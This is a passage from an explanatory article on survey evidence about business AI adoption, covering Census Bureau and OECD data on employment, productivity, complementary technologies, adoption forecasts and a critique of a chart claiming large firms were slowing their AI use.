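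The pattern predates chatbots. In the 2023 ABS, firms using AI most often reported no change in their number of workers, and those that reported a change were more likely to have added workers than cut them. Only 3.3 percent thought AI had lowered their workers' skill level.

None of these figures measures how many jobs AI has added or removed, because a firm counts the same whether it cut one job or 5,000. Weighting firms by employment gives essentially the same result, according to Tabarrok, and doesn't fix the problem, because it counts everyone at a firm that reported a cut, not just the people who lost their jobs. This matters if large and small firms move in opposite directions. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues surveyed finance chiefs and found little sign of a near-term fall in total employment, but larger companies expected AI to reduce their workforce and smaller ones expected modest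 gains. If a thousand small firms each hired one person and one bank cut 2,000 jobs, a firm-weighted table would show nearly every firm adding jobs, even though total employment fell by 1,000.

### Firm performance and job cuts

Bonney and colleagues also used regressions to estimate how AI use relates to firms' outcomes, holding other factors constant. Firms that use AI more broadly across functions, workers' tasks and operational investment tend to report better commercial performance. Firms that use AI in more functions and invest more in it are also more likely to report job decreases. Use in workers' tasks has no significant link to job decreases once the regression accounts for functions and investment.

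To illustrate the last result with invented numbers, suppose that among 2,000 AI-using firms, AI leads to job cuts at 1 percent of those that use it in few functions and 4 percent of those that use it in many, whatever their workers do.

| | Light use by workers | Heavy use by workers |
|---|---|---|
| AI in few functions | 8 of 800 firms cut jobs (1%) | 2 of 200 (1%) |
| AI in many functions | 8 of 200 (4%) | 32 of 800 (4%) |
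| All | 16 of 1,000 (1.6%) | 34 of 1,000 (3.4%) |

In the bottom row, heavy use by workers appears to double the risk to jobs. It makes no difference within any of the other rows, and the regression in effect compares firms within rows. Heavy use appears to matter only because it is more common at firms that use AI in many functions.

Workers who use a chatbot may keep the time they save, while a firm that reorganizes a whole function around AI may need fewer people. This interpretation is plausible and fits the difference between informal and formal use, but the regressions can't establish it. A firm whose sales are falling may cut staff and use AI in several functions to cover their work, in which case the need to cut jobs caused the adoption. Large firms also have more functions in which to use AI and more jobs to cut. A regression can control for size, but not for management's determination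 to cut costs, which nobody measured. The number of cases is also small, about 420 firms if 18 percent of the 117,000 respondents used AI and 2 percent of those reported a decrease.

The link between AI use and performance has the same weaknesses. Profitable firms have money and time to experiment. The BTOS also measures performance by asking someone at the firm to rate it from excellent to poor and say whether revenue has risen. The same person answers the AI questions, so a cheerful respondent may both rate the business highly and report more AI use. In *The Double Whammy of AI for Official Statistics*, a Census Bureau presentation, Jarmin (2026) reports that adopters perform better and more often expect to add staff than non-adopters, but warns that it is difficult to attribute these differences to AI using survey data.

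Bonney and colleagues could run a somewhat stronger test by comparing each firm's revenue and staffing before and after it first reports using AI, since the Bureau invites the same firms every 12 weeks for a year. This would control for firm characteristics that don't change over the year, though it would not be an experiment.

### How well firms can judge AI's effect on staffing

To answer the question about total employment accurately, a respondent would need to know what the firm's headcount would have been without AI, which nobody at the firm can observe. If a firm with 50 employees would have hired four more this winter but managed without them because of AI, then AI has lowered its employment by four. But its headcount is still 50, so the respondent will probably answer "did not change".

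A few such firms would overturn the result. If 5 percent of the firms that answered "did not change" had held back a hire because of AI, the true share with a decrease would be 6.8 percent instead of 2.0. The opposite error also occurs, since a firm that wins customers through better AI-written advertising may attribute its extra hires to a good year. The near-even split between increases and decreases is therefore weak evidence that the two effects cancel out.

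The form adds to the problem by offering no "do not know" option for the employment question. Respondents who aren't sure must guess or skip it, and "did not change" is the safest guess. The first supplement offered "do not know" for the question about replaced tasks, and 8 percent of AI-using firms chose it. Weighted by employment, the figure was 37 percent, with a standard error of about 7 points. So at large employers, the person filling in the form often couldn't tell whether AI had taken over any tasks, and an effect on total headcount is even harder to see. The second supplement removed the option from the task question too.

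Firms' own assessments of AI's effects are probably more reliable for small firms and recent changes. The owner of a six-person business, for example, knows why she didn't replace her bookkeeper. Goldschlag expects these assessments to get worse with time, because once a firm has used AI for a few years and made other investments around it, nobody can separate the effect of AI from that of everything else. He therefore considers these questions most useful during the transition.

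Firms' forecasts of job changes have not matched what firms later reported. In the winter of 2023-24, 6.1 percent of current or prospective AI users expected AI to reduce their employment within six months, and 6.5 percent expected it to increase. Two years later, only about 2 percent of users reported a decrease, and about 2 percent reported an increase. The answers don't show whether firms overestimated AI's effect or whether the changes came and respondents no longer thought of AI as the cause.

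The employment question also leaves out anyone who doesn't work for the firm. If a company stops commissioning freelance translators, its total employment is unchanged. As Bonney and colleagues noted in their paper on the first supplement, the survey also misses job losses at competitors that don't use AI and job gains at suppliers to firms that do.

Evidence on employment that doesn't rely on firms' own assessments is mixed. A Federal Reserve note (2026) compared BTOS adoption rates with online job postings and found no large overall effect so far. Tucker (2026), in the Census Bureau working paper *You're (not) Hired*, found that early-career hiring declined rapidly at the firms most exposed to AI compared with other firms. He estimates that interest-rate changes through 2023 may explain up to a quarter of the relative fall in early-career employment, but finds no evidence that they explain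 the drop in hiring. He measures exposure to AI, not reported use, so his findings don't directly contradict the supplement. But a firm that hires fewer graduates could still tell the Census Bureau, in good faith, that AI had not changed its employment.

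## AI use and other technologies

Firms that use AI are more likely than other firms to keep their records in digital form, to rent software and computing power over the internet (cloud computing) and to employ computer specialists. One possible reason is that AI benefits firms only when they also have these things. Another is that large, well-run firms buy more technology of all kinds. If AI does need the other technologies, it will spread only as fast as firms put them in place; otherwise, firms could start using AI without them.

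### When two technologies are complements

Economists call two technologies complements when having one raises the return to adopting the other. Let P(a, c) be a firm's yearly profit, where a is 1 if the firm uses AI and 0 if it doesn't, and c is the same for cloud computing. AI and cloud are complements if

P(1,1) − P(0,1) ≥ P(1,0) − P(0,0)

The left side is what AI adds to a firm's profit when the firm uses cloud computing, and the right side is what AI adds when it does not. If the two sides are equal, neither technology affects how much the other adds to profit.

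Suppose a firm earns 100 with neither technology, 98 with AI alone, 105 with cloud alone and 112 with both. AI raises earnings by 7 if the firm has cloud and lowers them by 2 if it doesn't, so the two are complements. The relation is symmetric, so cloud also adds more for a firm that uses AI (14) than for one that doesn't (5). This might explain why firms adopt the technologies in a fixed order. Cloud raises earnings on its own, but AI does so only if the firm already has cloud, so a firm that adopts one technology at a time will start with cloud.

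Nobody can observe all four profits for the same firm, so researchers compare different firms, and they do it in two main ways. One is to check joint adoption: if AI and cloud are complements, sensible firms will tend to have both or neither. The other is to compare performance, using a regression such as

performance = α + β₁a + β₂c + β₃(a × c) + other factors

The coefficient on the interaction term, β₃, is the gain from having both technologies minus the sum of their separate gains. In the example, β₁ is −2, β₂ is 5 and β₃ is 9.

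Firms can adopt two technologies together because of a common cause, even if neither makes the other more useful. In this invented population, small and large firms differ in how much technology they use, but within each group, firms with and without cloud are equally likely to use AI.

| | Firms with cloud | AI users among them | Firms without cloud | AI users among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 small firms | 200 | 10 (5%) | 600 | 30 (5%) |
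| 200 large firms | 150 | 60 (40%) | 50 | 20 (40%) |
| All 1,000 firms | 350 | 70 (20%) | 650 | 50 (7.7%) |

Taken together, firms with cloud are 2.6 times as likely to use AI, and size explains all of it.

Good management can fool the performance test in the same way. Suppose 100 of 1,000 firms are well managed and earn 200 each, the other 900 earn 100, and neither technology affects profit. Half of the well-managed firms adopt AI and, independently, half adopt cloud, compared with 10 percent of the others for each. Average profit then works out at 103 for firms with neither technology, 124 for firms with just one and 174 for firms with both. AI seems to add 50 with cloud and about 20 without it, though it adds nothing. (If half of all firms were well managed, the same arithmetic would make the two technologies look like substitutes. The bias can go either way.)

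Researchers can control for firm size fairly easily because they know it, but management quality is harder to control for. Most studies also use the logarithm of productivity instead of profit, which makes the interaction test stricter than the definition of complementarity. If AI and cloud each raise output by 10 percent, output goes from 100 to 110 with either and to 121 with both. AI adds 11 with cloud and 10 without it, but the interaction in logarithms is zero.

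### Layers in the American data

The technology module of the 2018 ABS asked which kinds of business information firms kept in digital form, which computing functions they bought as cloud services, and whether they used any of a list of advanced technologies, including robots and several kinds of AI. Zolas, Kroff and colleagues (2020) reported the first results in *Advanced Technologies Adoption and Use by U.S. Firms*, and McElheran and colleagues later used the same survey for their study of AI.

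| Layer | Zolas and colleagues | McElheran and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Some information in digital form | 90.2% | over 65% |
| Some cloud services | 78.4% | about 43% |
| Any of the advanced technologies | 10.3% | |
| AI | 6.6% | 5.8% |

The columns differ mostly because their denominators differ. Zolas and colleagues excluded firms that couldn't adopt the technology in question, such as a firm with no supply-chain information to digitize, and estimated answers for firms that skipped questions or didn't know. McElheran and colleagues give the share of their sample that reported each of the first two technologies.

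Zolas and colleagues describe technology adoption as a hierarchy. The vast majority of firms that bought cloud services also had digital records, and firms that used an advanced technology almost always bought cloud services. Most users of machine learning ran three or more computing functions in the cloud. Firms that used the most data-dependent kinds of AI, such as machine vision, were more likely to keep digital production records and analyze data in the cloud.

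This evidence is weaker than it looks. With 78 percent of firms buying cloud services, about 78 percent of AI users would buy them even if the two were unrelated. The researchers also used each firm's answers about cloud and digital records to estimate its missing answers about advanced technologies, so the estimated answers repeat the pattern and can't confirm it. The hierarchy comes from a single survey, which shows which technologies firms had in 2017 but not whether they acquired them in that order.

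Firms can also appear to adopt technologies together because respondents misread a question. The list of advanced technologies included automated storage, meaning machines that fetch goods in a warehouse. The firms that reported using it were concentrated in publishing and unusually likely to store data in the cloud. Zolas and colleagues concluded that many respondents had thought the question was about data storage, so they dropped the question. They had similar doubts about machine learning, which machine shops reported using suspiciously often.

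The module also allows a rough test of performance. Zolas and colleagues grouped firms by which of the three layers they had and estimated that firms with more layers were more likely to have introduced a new product or process. ITIF (2021), a Washington think tank, puts the increase at less than 5 percent for firms with only digital records or only cloud services, and higher for firms with both. This pattern alone doesn't show that the technologies are complements. For that, the increase for two technologies together must exceed the sum of their separate increases, for example more than 7 points if the separate increases are 3 and 4 points.

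### How much likelier AI is alongside cloud or robots

McElheran and colleagues compared firms in the same state and detailed industry, and of similar size and age. Those that bought cloud services were 5 percentage points more likely to use AI, and those with digital records were 2 points more likely. A 5-point gap is large when the overall rate is 5.8 percent. To turn it into a ratio, let *x* be the AI rate among firms without cloud. About 43 percent of firms had cloud, so

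*x* + 0.43 × 5.0 = 5.8

which gives an *x* of about 3.7 percent, and 8.7 percent for similar firms with cloud. Firms with cloud were therefore about 2.4 times as likely to use AI. With the 78 percent cloud share of Zolas and colleagues, the ratio would be 3.7.

The difference in AI use is larger between firms with and without robots. About 1.3 percent of firms used robotics, and 57.5 percent of those used AI, so 0.75 percent of all firms used both. Another 5.05 percent of all firms used AI without robots. Since 98.7 percent of firms had no robots, about 5.1 percent of those firms used AI.

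| Other technology | AI use with it | AI use without it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud services, comparing similar firms | 8.7% | 3.7% | 2.4 |
| Robotics, all firms | 57.5% | 5.1% | 11 |

The robot ratio of 11 doesn't adjust for firm size or industry, and robots are concentrated in large factories, where AI was common anyway. The ratio also partly reflects how AI was defined, because the five technologies that counted as AI included machine vision and driverless carts, which a factory may well buy as part of the same system as its robots. I think it shows little more than that automated factories automate several things at once. The cloud figure of 2.4 is more informative about complementarity, though it doesn't distinguish the effect of cloud use from that of good management.

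Cloud use and digital records also explain part of why larger firms use AI more. Firms between the 76th and 90th percentiles of employment in their industry were 2.5 percentage points more likely to use AI than firms below the median. When McElheran and colleagues compared firms with the same cloud use and digital records, the gap fell to 1.2 points. For the top 1 percent of firms, it fell from 8.6 points to 6.3, so most of their gap has some other explanation. Together, these factors explained less than 12 percent of the variation in AI use between firms.

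### The productivity advantage of AI users

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, has done the broadest work outside the United States. National statistics offices can't send firms' confidential answers abroad, so the OECD writes one statistical program, and experts in each country run it on that country's official surveys and send back the results.

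Calvino and Fontanelli (2023), in *A portrait of AI adopters across countries*, used this method for 11 countries. AI users were more productive than other firms, especially among the largest firms, but the advantage shrank considerably once the authors accounted for digital skills, fast internet and other digital technologies. Calvino, Costa and Haerle (2026), in *Digital technology diffusion in the age of AI*, extended the work to 15 countries, with surveys from 2017 to 2023, and measured productivity as sales per worker. Among firms of similar size, age and industry, AI users' advantage ranged from 7.7 percent in France to 31 percent in Belgium. With controls for skills and technology, the advantage remained statistically significant in only two of ten countries.

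A hypothetical example shows how the drop can arise. Suppose 90 percent of AI users use cloud computing, compared with 40 percent of other firms, and firms that use it are 20 percent more productive. AI users will then look about 10 percent more productive (0.5 × 20) even if AI has no effect on their productivity.

Still, a coefficient can lose statistical significance because the estimate became less precise, not because the effect is zero. This tends to happen when nearly all AI users have the technologies that the regression controls for. The controls can also remove part of AI's own effect. If a firm moved to the cloud in order to use AI, some of the gain that the regression attributes to cloud is due to the AI project.

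Calvino and colleagues added skills and technology to the regression as separate factors, without an interaction term, so their result doesn't test complementarity, though people often cite it as if it did. If AI raised productivity only in firms with cloud and skilled staff, this design would not show it. The result does show that the raw productivity gap is a poor estimate of what AI does for a firm. The same caution applies to a U.S. figure from the 2019 ABS. ITIF's *Adoption of Advanced Technologies Associated With Higher Labor Productivity in 2016–2018* (2022) reports that firms using at least one of five technologies, including AI and cloud computing, had 11.4 percent higher labor productivity than firms using none.

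Calvino (2026), in *AI, human capital and productivity*, attributes AI users' advantage mostly to selection, in that the firms that take up AI were already more digital and competitive. He notes that in France, the advantage of firms that develop their own AI doesn't seem to come from selection. Most firms buy their AI, so this exception covers a small minority.

### Skills, data and management

In the OECD study, AI use was positively associated with the use of other digital technologies in all nine countries that had the data, with computer skills in five of six, and with training in two of five. Calvino and colleagues also mapped which technologies firms tended to have together. In most countries, cloud services, fast broadband and the standard software for managing customers and company resources were at the center of the map, and AI was nearer the edge with other advanced tools.

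A firm whose share of graduates was 10 percentage points higher was also more likely to use AI, by about 5 percentage points in Denmark, 2.4 in the Netherlands and 1.5 in Portugal. In France, according to Calvino, computer engineers were a key driver of the adoption of predictive AI, which forecasts or classifies, both inside and outside technology companies.

The best evidence on management comes from *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which used AI questions that the researchers and the Census Bureau added to a mandatory 2021 survey of American manufacturing plants. Plants that used statistical models to make predictions were more likely to use AI, and so were plants that spent more on cloud computing. Spending on their own computers and servers was not linked to AI use. Among plants with otherwise similar technology, those that relied heavily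 on simple summaries and dashboards used less AI. So having data wasn't enough, and plants that already based decisions on forecasts were better placed to use AI as a forecasting tool.

AI use was higher in plants that closely tracked performance indicators and production targets, but lower in plants that tied pay and promotion to performance and quickly moved or dismissed weak performers. At least in factories, "good management" is therefore too broad a term for the practices associated with AI use.

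### The productivity J-curve

A technology that needs complements can make a firm less productive before it makes it more productive. The firm pays for the system, retrains people, changes its processes and perhaps runs the old line alongside the new one before the benefits arrive. Productivity therefore follows a J-shaped curve over time, dipping and then rising above its starting point. Dips reflect real disruption, but part of a dip may be an accounting illusion, because staff who spend months redesigning a process are a cost now, while the better process doesn't count as output.

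McElheran, Yang and colleagues looked for the dip in two datasets. One is the 2021 plant survey, which 68 percent of plants answered. Its average plant had about 170 employees and was 29 years old. The other follows about 55,000 manufacturing firms from 2012 to 2017 and takes their AI use from the 2018 ABS. The researchers combined each plant's or firm's answers into an index of AI use, then estimated the change in productivity associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in the index. A standard deviation is roughly the typical distance from the average.

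| Method | Comparison | Change in productivity |
|---|---|---|
| Regression with many controls | Plants with more and less AI in 2021 | −1.3% |
| Instrumental variable | Plants whose AI use depended on having the expertise | about −44% |
| Within-firm change | Each firm with itself, 2012 and 2017 | about −2% |

The first two rows show total factor productivity, which is output relative to all inputs, including labor, equipment and materials.

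The first estimate illustrates the common-cause problem. With few controls, plants that used more AI produced more. The advantage became statistically insignificant once the researchers compared plants of similar size and industry, and it became a loss when they also accounted for management, equipment and other factors. However, plants that had been more productive or faster-growing before 2021 were no more likely to use AI in 2021, and on some measures less likely. If struggling plants were turning to AI for help, their existing problems would explain some of the 1.3 percent loss.

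The 44 percent estimate should be interpreted with more care because it relies on an instrumental variable, which is something that shifts AI use but has no other connection with productivity. The instrument here is whether the plant manager named a lack of AI expertise as a barrier. Plants whose managers didn't name it used about 8 percent more AI. If that means 0.08 standard deviations, productivity differed between the two groups by only about 5 percent, and the method divides that difference by 0.08 to estimate the effect of a full standard deviation of AI use. The division would also multiply by twelve any small productivity difference unrelated to AI.

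In one of several checks, the researchers looked at workshops that make one-off products, where the barrier had no bearing on AI use. It had no significant link to productivity there either, as expected if the method is sound. They also say that the estimate applies to marginal adopters, about 3 percent of the plants. These plants were 60 percent less likely than average to be highly digitized, which fits the idea that AI lowers productivity when plants adopt it without its complements. In an April 2025 draft, the researchers called the findings "causal evidence", but in the more cautious December draft they say the method isn't meant to give a definitive causal estimate. The dip of 1 to 2 percent is the more reliable figure, and the 44 percent is better read as a sign that some plants did very badly.

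Among firms still in the data in 2021, those that had used AI in 2017 had grown faster in employment, sales and sales per worker. A one-standard-deviation increase in AI use was associated with 0.8 percent more employment growth over the four years, while employment across manufacturing fell by 1.5 percent. Among younger plants, it was associated with about 2 percent more growth in labor productivity, roughly the size of the earlier loss. These averages leave out firms that failed during the dip, so they overstate the recovery a firm could have expected when deciding in 2017 whether to use AI. The data also don't include each firm's adoption date, so the length of the dip is unknown.

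Several details support disruption, rather than accounting, as the cause of the productivity losses. Plants that adopted AI held more half-finished goods, bought more industrial robots and cut workers. Losses were concentrated in plants at least 25 years old, which also dropped some useful management routines, such as reviewing performance indicators with shop-floor staff. The researchers estimate that the lost routines account for about half of the productivity loss in old plants. Firms whose strategy was to enter new markets lost less. Plants that didn't use AI did better if other plants in the same company used it, so plant-level losses overstate the company's overall loss.

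If productivity follows a J-curve, dipping when a firm starts using AI and rising later, comparing users with non-users today understates AI's eventual effect on users. When adoption is growing fast, many users may still be in the dip. In the BTOS, the share of firms using AI rose from 17.3 percent in November 2025 to 24.6 percent in early October 2026, so at least about 30 percent of the October users had started since November.

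### Whether generative AI needs the lower layers

All of this evidence predates the wide use of generative AI. The ABS module covers 2017, the factory survey 2021, and the last OECD surveys 2023. In 2020, Zolas and colleagues reasoned that small firms had little use for machine learning because they had little data to apply it to. A firm can use a chatbot without data of its own, because the AI company has already trained it on other people's text. The AI company also provides the computing power and most of the engineering, and the customer can use the chatbot through a browser.

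The recent American results fit this account. The smallest firms no longer trail somewhat larger ones, and most adopters changed nothing about their business to use AI. Bonney and colleagues also find workers using AI in firms that haven't adopted it, which would be hard with a machine-vision system.

The 2026 figures for Finland and Spain allow a rough estimate of how many Spanish firms use AI without paying for cloud services. In Finland, 85 percent of firms paid for cloud services and 55 percent used AI, so at most 65 percent of cloud customers used AI. In Spain, 39.4 percent paid for cloud services and 33.6 percent used AI. If Spanish cloud customers used AI at the 65 percent rate, they would account for 25.5 percentage points of the 33.6 percent. The other 8 points would have to come from firms that pay for no cloud services. These AI users would make up about one in eight firms without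 paid cloud services and a quarter of all Spanish AI users.

The calculation assumes that cloud customers in Spain and Finland are comparable, though Spain's are a smaller and perhaps keener group. Still, every Spanish AI user could be a cloud customer only if 85 percent of Spanish cloud customers used AI. The layers remain even on these numbers, because Spanish cloud customers would be nearly five times as likely to use AI as other firms.

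Danish evidence also suggests that digital infrastructure still matters for AI adoption. *Who Adopts AI?* (Pulito, Pytlikova and colleagues, 2026) links two waves of official firm surveys to employee records. It finds that the predictors of adoption vary considerably across AI technologies, but that firm size and digital infrastructure predict adoption broadly. A single rate for "AI" combines technologies that need a lot of groundwork with others that need almost none, and the mix has shifted toward those that need little.

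Reported barriers are consistent with this, though the surveys aren't comparable. In the 2021 factory survey, 43 percent of plant managers named cost as a reason for not using AI or for delaying it, 28 percent had trouble finding a use for it, and 12 percent lacked the expertise. Only about 1 percent named uncertainty over regulation or standards. By 2025-26, the most common explanation among American firms with no plans to use AI was that it didn't apply to their business. Subscriptions at a few dozen dollars a month make cost less of a barrier, but a roofing firm, for example, may still not know how to use AI in its work.

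I suspect the preconditions in the old hierarchy now affect how far a firm gets with AI more than whether it starts. A firm can use AI to draft an advertisement without any preparation. But a system that answers customers' questions about their orders needs order records that are digital, correct and in one place, and someone has to decide what the system may promise. If this is right, the J-curve should be shallow for the many firms that have changed nothing, with little disruption and little gain. The finding that 89 percent of executives saw no effect on productivity is consistent with this, but equally consistent with AI not doing much for those firms yet.

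Future surveys will have trouble using joint adoption to show whether firms that use AI still need older kinds of cloud service, because a paid chatbot is itself software that a firm rents over the internet. A respondent who counts the chatbot as a cloud service will report using both AI and cloud after buying only the chatbot. The overlap between the two would then rise even if firms had stopped needing the older cloud services.

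## Forecasting deployment from survey data

In the BTOS, the Census Bureau asks each business whether it used AI in the last two weeks and whether it expects to use AI during the next six months. The second question provides a forecast that anyone can check six months later by comparing the share of businesses that expected to use AI with the share that report using it.

### What firms expect of themselves

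*AI Expectations and Outcomes*, a July 2026 working paper by Highfill and Samuels from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), compares firms' expected AI use with their actual use from 2023 to 2026. It found that AI use at first grew more slowly than firms had expected, then briefly faster, and most recently at about the expected pace. In the third quarter of 2023, according to TechInformed, firms expected the share using AI to grow by over 25 percent within six months, and it grew by 14 percent. In the last quarter of 2025, over 20 percent of firms expected to use AI within six months, and just over 21 percent did in the spring of 2026.

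The early miss was small in absolute terms. With about 4 percent of firms using AI, growth of a quarter is one percentage point and growth of 14 percent is just over half a point. (The published national readings rose faster that winter, from 3.7 percent in September 2023 to 5.4 percent in February 2024, so the paper presumably averages the data differently.)

The U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use* found that firms' predictions came within 2 percentage points of actual use on average, though accuracy varied greatly across industries. Under the old wording, the national rate rose by only about 1.5 points every six months, so always predicting no change would have been about as accurate.

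The national figures are a harder test. The forecasts in the table come from Allen, the Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026), the Census Bureau, and the Bureau's two papers on the AI supplements. The 2026 outcomes come from Kent Applied.

| When firms answered | Share expecting to use AI within six months | Share using AI about six months later | Forecast error |
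|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 6.6% | 5.7% | 0.9 points too high |
| Start of 2025 | about 9% | about 9% | close to zero |
| September 2025 | about 14% | no comparable reading | unknown |
| Winter 2025–26 | 22% | 21.1% | 0.9 points too high |
| April 2026 | at most 23% | 24.6% | at least 1.6 points too low |

AI use rose in 2026, so a forecast of no change would have been too low by about 3 percentage points in the summer and nearly 5 in October. Firms' own forecasts were much closer. In September 2025, firms forecast their largest increase, to 4 points above actual use at the time, but that forecast cannot be checked because the Bureau reworded the question two months later.

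We would expect even firms that know their plans perfectly to overpredict slightly. A firm that will use AI once in the next six months can truthfully say it expects to use it, but it will probably answer no when the Bureau asks about a particular two weeks. This makes the underprediction in the last row more striking. Firms in the spring of 2026 didn't foresee how quickly AI use would spread over the summer.

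Forecast errors also varied by sector. Goldschlag, writing for EIG, reported that in November 2025, firms in manufacturing, wholesale trade and educational services expected AI use to rise by 5 to 6 percentage points in six months. Firms in finance and professional services, which already used AI more, expected a rise of about 3 points. By late June, use had risen from about 30 to 36 percent in finance and from about 33 to 37.6 percent in professional services. Sector rates are noisy, but Highfill and Samuels also found that these two sectors had underestimated their growth.

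Individual firms may forecast poorly even when the expected and actual national totals match. Suppose 180 of 1,000 firms use AI, another 40 expect to start, and 211 use it six months later. Perhaps 31 of the 40 started as planned, or perhaps only 10 did and another 21 firms with no plans started because a supplier added a chatbot to their software. The Bureau invites the same firms every 12 weeks, so it could check which is closer to the truth.

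Forecasts are most useful when a trend is about to change, and the evidence is mixed on whether firms' expectations give advance warning. Goldschlag found that expected use started climbing in August 2024, about six months before growth in actual use sped up. But Poleg, in *Business AI adoption accelerated before the survey changed*, fitted two connected straight lines to the actual rates and found that they fit best when they met around August 25, 2024, with growth rising from 1.2 to 4.4 percentage points a year. If use sped up that August, expectations rose at the same time and gave no warning. Poleg calls the date exploratory, and the data are probably too noisy to settle a difference of a few months. Either way, extending the old trend from September 2024 would have predicted about 7 percent for September 2025, when the actual rate was 9.6 percent.

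Firms' reasons for adopting AI predict even less than their plans do. Highfill and Samuels also compared the motives that AI users gave in the 2019 ABS, for the years 2016 to 2018, with later changes in production in their industries. Industries where many adopters wanted to expand their range of products had faster productivity growth. Where adopters wanted to automate labor, the researchers found no statistically significant fall in labor's contribution to output growth, though these industries used more capital and bought fewer services from other firms. Only about 3 percent of firms used AI in those years, so their motives were unlikely to have a clear effect on whole industries.

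### Extending the curve

Six months is a short horizon for anyone planning a power station or a pension system. The usual way to look further ahead is to assume an S-curve and extend it. The standard form is the logistic curve, in which

p ÷ (K − p) grows by the same factor *g* every year

Here p is the share of firms using AI, and K is the ceiling, the share that will eventually use it. When K is 100 percent, the left side is the odds that a firm uses AI.

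Two readings and an assumed ceiling are enough to draw such a curve. The any-function series starts at 17.3 percent in mid-November 2025 and reaches 24.6 percent in early October 2026, 46 weeks (0.88 years) later.

With a ceiling of 100 percent, the ratio of firms using AI to firms not using it rose from 17.3 ÷ 82.7 = 0.209 to 24.6 ÷ 75.4 = 0.326. It grew by a factor of 1.56 in 0.88 years, or about 1.66 a year. At that pace, it would grow by a factor of about 7.5 over four more years, to 2.45. The share of firms using AI in October 2030 would then be 100 × 2.45 ÷ 3.45, or 71 percent.

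With a ceiling of 50 percent, the ratio of the share to its distance from the ceiling rises from 0.529 (17.3 ÷ 32.7) to 0.969 (24.6 ÷ 25.4), which is growth by a factor of 1.99 a year. After four more years at that rate, the ratio is about 15 and the share is about 47 percent (50 × 15 ÷ 16).

| Date | Ceiling 100% | Ceiling 50% | Ceiling 30% | BTOS reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 16, 2025 | 17.3% | 17.3% | 17.3% | 17.3% |
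| April 19, 2026 | 20.6% | 20.7% | 21.2% | 19.8% |
| October 4, 2026 | 24.6% | 24.6% | 24.6% | 24.6% |
| October 2027 | 35% | 33% | 28% | |
| October 2028 | 47% | 40% | 30% | |
| October 2030 | 71% | 47% | 30% | |

All three curves pass exactly through the first and last readings, as would a curve with any other ceiling above 24.6 percent. Once the ceiling is chosen, the two readings determine the curve's two unknowns, its starting level and its growth factor, so the exact fit is not evidence for any particular ceiling.

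The readings in between do little to distinguish the curves with ceilings of 100 and 50 percent. In April 2026, the two curves are 0.15 points apart, which is less than the margin of sampling error on a single reading, about 0.6 points. The gap doesn't become easy to see until around October 2027, when it is about 2 points.

Growth slows as a logistic curve approaches its ceiling, which in principle makes it possible to estimate the ceiling. On any logistic curve, the percentage growth in the share of users falls steadily from the start. But the American 12-week averages grew by 6, then 10, then 12 percent, so no logistic curve fits them, whatever its ceiling. Something else changed during the year. Better models or more persuasive salespeople might have raised the growth factor, and a formula that assumes a constant factor can't account for that.

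The 2030 forecast depends heavily on the assumed growth rate, even if the ceiling is known to be 100 percent. If the odds that a firm uses AI keep growing at the slowest pace of the past year, 7 percent every 12 weeks, about 51 percent of firms will use it in October 2030. At the fastest pace, 16 percent, about 80 percent will.

The ceiling has to be estimated from evidence other than the curve itself. Denmark and Finland already report rates of 59 and 55 percent, so a ceiling of 50 percent is too low for the European measure, which covers firms with at least 10 employees. The American rate includes millions of smaller firms and covers only the last two weeks, so its ceiling could well be lower. Many American firms without AI also say that it doesn't apply to their business, and some of them may be right. But the ceiling can rise as AI gains new uses, since a roofer with no use for a chatbot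 may have a use for software that answers the phone.

For the next half year, the choice of ceiling hardly matters. The curves with ceilings of 100 and 50 percent give 29.6 and 28.9 percent for April 2027. Published forecasts that rest on the official rates mostly look about this far ahead, which is as far as the data can support. (The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues look three years ahead, but from a much higher starting point, and they expect use to rise only from 69 to 75 percent.)

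### The Apollo chart

In September 2025, Apollo's chief economist, Torsten Slok, published a chart in which AI use among the largest firms fell from about 14 to 12 percent. Apollo's *AI Adoption Rate Trending Down for Large Companies* concluded that the data were "starting to show a slowdown in AI adoption for large companies".

Reports of the decline became more dramatic as other outlets repeated them. ITPro's *Large enterprises could be wavering on AI adoption* called the decline small and perhaps temporary, but also a sign of hesitation. Wilkins, in *Data Shows That AI Use Is Now Declining at Large Companies*, saw "signs of a major slowdown". Fortune (2025) described a reversal after a steep climb in use among large firms, from 3.7 percent in September 2023 to 9.2 percent in the second quarter of 2025. Those look like the rates for firms of all sizes, because large firms were above 13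 percent by then on Apollo's chart.

Willison (2025), in *Recreating the Apollo AI adoption rate chart with GPT-5, Python and Pyodide*, redrew Apollo's chart from the Bureau's spreadsheet. Apollo's line was a moving average of the latest six surveys. The individual survey readings were more jagged, peaking at 14.5 percent, and the last one rose while Apollo's line was still falling.

A six-survey average can fall while the latest readings rise, because each new survey moves it by one sixth of the difference between the new reading and the one that drops out. In an invented series of 12, 14, 15, 15, 14, 12, 10, 11 and 13 percent, the last two readings are rising, but each replaces a higher one from 12 weeks before, so the average falls from 13.3 to 12.8 to 12.5 percent. Such an average is late to show both recoveries and slumps.

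Averaging six surveys is still sensible, but the average remains noisy for large firms. Wilkins said the survey compiles data from over 1.2 million firms, but that is the size of the whole sample. Only about 440 large firms reply to each survey, so a rate of 13 percent has a standard error of about 1.6 points in one survey and 0.65 points in the six-survey average. A fall of nearly 2 points between two of the averages is roughly twice the standard error of that difference, which would be fairly unusual for two dates picked in advance. But the chart has seven lines covering almost two years, and people naturally pick out the steepest drop.

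Another possible cause is a change in the sample. The U.S. Census Bureau replaced its whole sample on July 14, 2025, according to its *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology V6*, so three of the six surveys in the chart's final average came from different firms than the other three. The evidence for this explanation is weak, because AI use didn't dip when the Bureau replaced the sample again in July 2026.

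The slowdown was at least partly real. Allen found that growth in AI use had slowed around the second quarter of 2025 in most of the large industries he examined, though not in finance. A later Apollo note, *AI Adoption Rates Starting to Flatten Out*, extended the claim to firms of every size and added Ramp's payment data as support.

Reading the chart as a sign that large firms were turning away from AI gave the wrong forecast for the following year. The Ramp index passed one half in March 2026. In the BTOS, according to Willison, use rose in every size class between February and October 2026, and by about 10 percentage points among the largest firms. The BTOS figures use the broader question, so large firms may still have paused their use of AI in production in the summer of 2025.

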